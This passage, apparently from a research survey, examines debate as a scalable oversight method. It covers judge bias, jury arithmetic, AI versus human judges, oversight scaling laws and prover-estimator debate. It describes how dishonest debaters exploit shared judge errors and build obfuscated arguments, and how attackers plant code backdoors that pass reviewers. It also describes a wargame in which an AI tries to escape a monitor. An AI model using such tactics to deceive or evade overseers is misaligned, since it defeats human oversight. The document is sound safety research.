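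In the detective study, speaking order appeared to affect judges more than any of the manipulations did. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order, and the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. Repeating each debate with the order reversed would separate these explanations. In practice, developers could remove most of any order bias by running each debate in both orders or having debaters write simultaneously.

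### Errors that every judge shares

A court reduces the influence of one person's biases by using a jury. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics behind this in the eighteenth century. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and larger juries are right more often.

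| Judges' errors | 1 judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| The same 40% of questions fool everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently | 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |

When judges make errors independently, those who get a question right usually outvote those who get it wrong. Adding judges doesn't help if they all get the same questions wrong. If a trick fools most people but not everyone, a larger jury is more likely to have a majority who fell for it.

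Shared errors are especially dangerous in debate because a debater can look for them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes systematic human error as a recognised weak point of debate. In the protocols it considers, a large question branches into smaller ones, and people answer only those at the ends of the branches. The dishonest debater has some control over which of these questions the person gets.

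A debater could exploit a judge's false belief in the prime-counting debate from Irving and colleagues' paper, where Bob traces Alice's false total to a single number for the judge to check. Suppose a human judge firmly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice adds one to the true total and counts 91 as a prime. Bob correctly traces the error to 91, but the judge rules for Alice. She can win this way every time, even if the judge is right about every other number. If the judge instead made random errors on 5% of all numbers, Alice would win only 5% of the time, wherever she hid the lie.

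According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win in this way, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. They also predict that larger juries will not help when their members share a bias, and consider it crucial how well judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer towards.

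A hypothetical example shows why diverse judges help and why the worst case is hard to guard against. Suppose each judge permanently misjudges 1% of the numbers below a million. With one judge, Alice can lie successfully about roughly 10,000 numbers. With three judges whose errors are unrelated, she must fool at least two, and only about 300 numbers allow that. The jury would then almost never misjudge a number chosen at random, but Alice needs only one that it gets wrong. With seven such judges she must fool four, and the expected count of suitable numbers falls below one. If all seven misjudge the same numbers, she can still lie successfully about 10,000 of them.

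### Votes and discussions

The human votes in the study by Carro and colleagues roughly match this arithmetic. If people are right 61% of the time after a debate and err independently, a majority of three should be right about 66% of the time. Ordinary voting gave 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Giving confidence some weight made sense because people who were at least 75% sure after reading a debate were right 74% of the time. But confidence won't necessarily track accuracy in other settings. In the detective study, the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

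People were no more accurate after discussing the question with one another (62.2%) than before (63.0%). Among people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant.

AI juries face a greater risk of shared errors, because many models have similar training data and some are copies of one another. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct, found that the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. Three independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 97%. The jury gained almost none of that improvement because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

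Carro and colleagues found the same with panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed each copy to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the subject, and split each panel as evenly as an odd number allows. Voting after a debate produced no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When the copies had to discuss the question and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

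The discussions led judges to conform. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. Judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave in 26% of the time, compared with 18% for those alone in holding the wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that a lie is harder to tell than to refute. The evidence for that is weak because the copies were playing assigned roles and may have followed some instructions more persistently than others.

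Panels of seven that mixed models from different developers improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped. The team did not test voting with mixed panels, the arrangement that jury theory most clearly supports.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

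Most debate research now uses AI judges because they are cheap and fast. The results apply to people only if people and AI judges respond in similar ways, and comparisons so far are inconsistent. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19, while AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, or 78.5% when given human-like personas. The personas were meant to imitate the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, so 78.5% is a poor prediction of the participants' accuracy, even though it is a good score for a supervisor.

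Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges without assigning them any beliefs, with these results:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

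Of the five larger models, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after a debate fell just short of significance, but its drop of nearly 8 points after a consultancy was significant. The small Gemma model went from fairly good to no better than guessing.

The researchers conclude that debate helps people but does not reliably help weaker AI judges. The comparison is uneven, however, because the larger models probably knew most of these facts from training and had little room to improve. After a debate they were still right 79% to 96% of the time, compared with 58% for people, so a developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these questions would choose the AI judges.

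To make the comparison fairer, the team also told AI judges to start from a correct or an incorrect general belief, which brought their initial accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not that of the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 judges told to hold the incorrect belief became less accurate after the debate, falling from 13% to 8%. The team had instructed judges to answer sincerely from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept its view may therefore have been closed-minded, or it may just have been following the instruction to answer from that viewpoint.

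AI judges also have prior beliefs that no one assigned to them. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that models scored bare assertions they agreed with above well-made arguments for the opposite view in debate judging, fact-checking and essay scoring. The models often identified an argument as weak but inflated its score anyway. Recchia and colleagues had found a comparable effect in people, who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. But people and models may hold different false beliefs, so a debate that corrects one group may have no effect on the other.

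The detective study offers some evidence that people share AI judges' weaknesses. The researchers selected the manipulations for their effect on AI judges, and people's judgments then shifted in the same direction. Average accuracy was also similar, with the six AI judges right in 13 of 24 verdicts on unmanipulated debates (54%) and people right in 51%. But the two groups struggled with different stories. The models did worst on a case about a diamond necklace, where two of six were correct, compared with 66% of the people who explained their verdicts. People did worst on a case about a missing briefcase, where only 29% of those who explained their verdicts were right and the models split evenly. Liu and colleagues had planned a formal comparison of human and AI judges but left it out of the final analysis.

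With so few stories, these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the rest of the evidence, in which AI judges sometimes predict the direction of an effect on people and rarely its size. AI judges are therefore a cheap way to search for rhetoric that might mislead people. Researchers still need human participants to find out how many people it misleads and whether it works better for wrong answers than for right ones.

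## Whether oversight keeps up as the capability gap widens

In most of these experiments, the models were only a little more capable than their judges. The gaps that worry people most are much wider and hard to study in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that choosing a task is difficult because ordinary RLHF already works well on simple tasks, while training never gets started on tasks that are too complex for current models.

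When both debaters improve equally and the judge stays the same, the debaters remain evenly matched, and the judge may benefit from their competition. A monitor facing an increasingly strong opponent has no such help. Evidence that stronger debaters help a judge is therefore a poor guide to how long a monitor can remain effective alone, and a monitor's failure doesn't show that debate would fail.

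### Rating overseers and their opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of winning changes with the capability gap. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They calculated the overseer's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings, using the same formula Khan and colleagues used for debaters.

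The team then related these ratings to each model's general ability, g, using its rating on Chatbot Arena. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability, g₁, to play a game at all. Above that level its rating rises in a straight line, until at g₂ more ability stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, for example, however clever they are. The fitted form is

E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) for g between g₁ and g₂,

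with a constant rating of E₁ below that range and E₂ above it. The slope, α, is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose rating rises with general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly killing them | Both, the villagers' faster | 13.5% |
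| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds | The judge's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects a hidden fault in a program | Both, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The monitor's | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. The estimated success rate for oversight at this gap is 51.7% in Debate, far higher than in the other three games. That is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates for all four games generally fall as the gap widens.

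These figures are also extrapolations. The strongest model in the study had a general rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, so no two models were more than 274 points apart.

The slopes depend more directly on the data. In debate, the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as their general ability rose, which means that a given judge did about equally well with weak and strong debaters. This is better than a steady decline, but Khan and colleagues found an improvement. The difference is surprising because the ratings were flat even on QuALITY, where both studies hid the story from the judge. However, Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

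In Backdoor Code, an attacker had to change a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. Attackers' success rose steeply with model strength because stronger models were better at producing a change that worked. The reviewer was just as likely to notice a working backdoor from a stronger model as one from a weaker model. This kind of improvement must stop when a model's backdoors nearly always work, so extending the trend to much stronger models may exaggerate the danger.

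Wargames depended heavily on a third model, which narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. This model had its own quirks, such as introducing a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma in 12% of the games. Stronger models used much the same strategies as weaker ones as the escaping AI, which may be why they didn't win more often. The game may therefore be a poor guide to what a capable model could do outside a story.

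### Crossing the gap in stages

Developers might avoid a wide capability gap by overseeing models in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

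Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and an overseer has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The goal is to oversee a model that is 400 points stronger.

| Stages | Gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% |

Two stages are better than one here, but four are worse. If the overseer had no initial advantage, its chance of success would be 9% with one stage and 6% with two. Adding stages therefore cannot make a protocol work if it gives equally able opponents an even chance. The team's estimated success rates for the four games already assume the best number of stages.

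The calculation treats the stages as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages might affect one another, so errors could build up or partly cancel out.

In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues also suggest that AI development may more realistically involve each generation of models judging the next than people directly overseeing superhuman AI. The modest capability gap in their experiment would then be closer to the one that matters. But the gap would still need to stay small at each stage, since their model hacked the judge sooner when they weakened the judge.

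### Better critics and less obvious mistakes

As models improve, they get better at finding mistakes, but their own mistakes may also become harder to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared these two effects in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study. They trained five language models of different ability to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

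People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could read a model's criticisms. With these criticisms, they were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in a summary that a person had deliberately written to mislead.

The larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also generally better at criticising their own work. Their ability to criticise kept pace with their ability to write convincing summaries, although the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding long numbers. This supports the optimistic view, but the models had learned to criticise by imitating people and were not rewarded for misleading anyone.

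Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues also found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between their ability to detect a flawed answer and their ability to explain the flaw. A debater with this weakness might detect that its opponent was wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) later measured judges working without a critic. In it, 15 models checked solutions written by 15 models. When the writers were more capable, the checkers accepted nearly all of their correct solutions but had more trouble detecting the wrong ones. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to spot. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole solution looked sound. Strong models' mistakes also tend to come on harder problems, which may explain part of the effect.

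Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can make up for this only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic may be unable to counter some arguments even if it is as capable as the model that wrote them.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In theory, a judge can oversee a very long calculation in little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits a judge must read grows at most with the logarithm of the calculation's size, measured in simple logical operations. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30 and of a trillion about 40, so going from a billion operations to a trillion raises this limit by only about a third. But the judge can read so little only if the debaters can find the part of the calculation that matters.

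In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to that point into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to know which one.

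The debate then halves the number of ranges each round, as in the prime-counting example that Irving and colleagues' theory can handle. In that example, Bob could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's figures was wrong. Here he can only guess which 512 ranges contain the factor, then which 256, and so on, so after ten rounds he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and Alice wins. Real ranges would still be far too large for a judge to check at this point, and more rounds would make Bob's chances even worse.

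Now suppose that Alice gives a sound argument with 1,024 steps and Bob is dishonest. He can say the same thing the honest Bob said, that there must be a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an unspecific objection and a step that turns out to be true. A judge who sides with Alice will nearly always accept the false argument, and one who sides with Bob will let him defeat any sound argument by making the same objection.

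Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart. Even an honest argument could already need about 30 separate claims with less than half of it written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides might disagree only about whether a claim was 96% or nearly 100% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

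A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. It picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same with more claims. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater is then almost certainly arguing from some false premises, but it may know no better than its opponent which ones they are.

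This undermines the central premise of the case for debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' mathematical result is unaffected because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only claims that someone with the same computing power could verify. Making both debaters stronger doesn't necessarily help, because a more capable dishonest debater can choose claims that are too hard for its equally capable opponent, just as Alice could choose a larger number.

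Long arguments are easier to check if they are robust. Suppose Alice's conclusion would still hold unless at least 100 of her 1,024 steps were false. If her conclusion is wrong, a judge who checks ten random steps has about a 64% chance of finding a false one. If only one step were false, the chance would be about 1%. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough to check this way. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if the expert can't break that judgement into steps a layperson could verify.

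They also gave examples from free-form debates, in which people argue in ordinary prose without listing separate claims. It was less clear how useful the tactic was there, because a dishonest debater can also be ambiguous, change the subject or misinterpret its opponent. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Irving thinks most later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, in which case their absence from those experiments is not reassuring.

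### Making the prover find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose changing debate so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

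1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims that would settle it, and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice chooses one of these claims, and they repeat the process with that claim as the new question.
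5. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true.

Each round includes a check on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous one. The protocol draws a set of answers to the smaller claims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the larger claim. If *p* is the probability that Bob gave the larger claim, Alice's reward is

weight × *a* × (*m* − *p*).

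Here *m* is 1 if the drawn answers imply that the larger claim is true and 0 if they don't, except in the last round, when *m* is the judge's verdict. Alice's bet, *a*, is +1 if she said that Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight increases every round, so Alice can make up for earlier losses by exposing Bob late in the debate. She also earns a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate.

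Suppose Alice makes ten claims that the judge could check directly, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too low. Ignoring the weight, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is (9 × 0.1 − 0.9) / 10 = 0. If Bob had to find the false claim himself, she would win nine times out of ten.

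### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest Bob can use the same strategy against a sound argument. If the conclusion depends on all ten claims and all ten are true, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion. With 100 necessary claims, each estimate could be off by only 0.01. An honest Alice would earn very little for pointing out such small errors.

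Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each claim has little effect on the conclusion. If an argument needs all of its 100 claims, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

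Evidence from many sources is usually more stable. If 40 of 60 studies show that a drug works, about 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong before most studies no longer supported it. If those 10 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In software, Alice would need to provide enough tests that the case for her program didn't depend on any single one.

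The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of times Alice and Bob break a claim into smaller ones:

- If Alice knows the right answer to every claim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small error, where *c* is the share of her initial answers that are correct.

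If ρ is 2 and *d* is 6, an honest Alice earns at least 1/128. An Alice whose answers are right 60% of the time can earn at most 0.6/128 plus the small error, so training should favour correct answers. This upper limit holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated, so instability doesn't let false arguments win. But the protocol may reject a true answer if Alice has no stable argument for it.

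Mathematical proofs are a difficulty because a single false step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. But this doesn't help when an expert or a model knows an answer from experience and cannot break it into defensible claims, because the theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every claim in her argument.

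Prover-estimator debate could produce a useful training signal in far fewer debates than random search. Suppose each claim splits into five and this happens six times, so the full argument has 5^6, or 15,625, parts. If Bob searched at random for one hidden flaw, he would find it about once in 15,625 debates. With ρ equal to 2, prover-estimator debate needs only on the order of 2^6, or 64, debates.

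Bob's estimates may require a lot of computation, however. The bound on that computation includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is about 164,000 for five claims and almost 11 billion for ten. Other factors increase the bound further, especially if the estimates need to be very accurate. A real model might need much less computation than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

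The proof also only shows that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability, and the researchers published a corrected version in July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes the protocol as progress on a problem that had cast doubt on the original promise of debate.

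### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained two copies of Llama 3.2, each with only 1 billion parameters, on QuALITY questions, one as the prover and the other as the estimator. Both could read the story each question was about. A stronger model took the place of the human judge.

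Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover behaved much like the original model, and its average reward remained mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

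Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what models learn in training. In their abstract, they report that models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. But the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting those weaknesses. They also describe the failures as structural rather than a result of the models' size, yet they list small models among the likely causes.

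The experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The prover often could not form a coherent argument, let alone a stable one, and it probably couldn't judge all of its own claims correctly. The training rules also differed from the theory, in which the estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's and a judge checks only the last claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the stronger model's verdicts about individual claims. This should have made the estimator's job easier, so its failure to improve suggests that the models or the training data were inadequate.

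The failure therefore lies mainly in the implementation, and the researchers say their results do not refute the theory. They also kept the debates short and did not measure obfuscation, so they could not have shown whether the protocol prevents it.

Still, the theory leaves open whether models can learn the strategies it describes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters cannot learn it. They construct problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a limited number of mistakes, but that two opposing debaters cannot learn.

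They also show that a judge's errors can do lasting damage. In some of their problems, the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes in total if every verdict is right, where *d* can be any whole number above 1. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. A model could therefore be wrong much more often than its judge. These results don't show that debate training usually fails, because the researchers designed the problems as worst cases and Kenton and colleagues' simpler form of debate did improve a model in practice.

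Guan and Hou propose building up to a harder test in stages. They would first make sure the verdicts on simple claims are reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and then train both models together. If that worked, researchers could give the prover long arguments containing a hidden flaw that the researchers know about, and see whether the estimator still wins when neither model can find the flaw.
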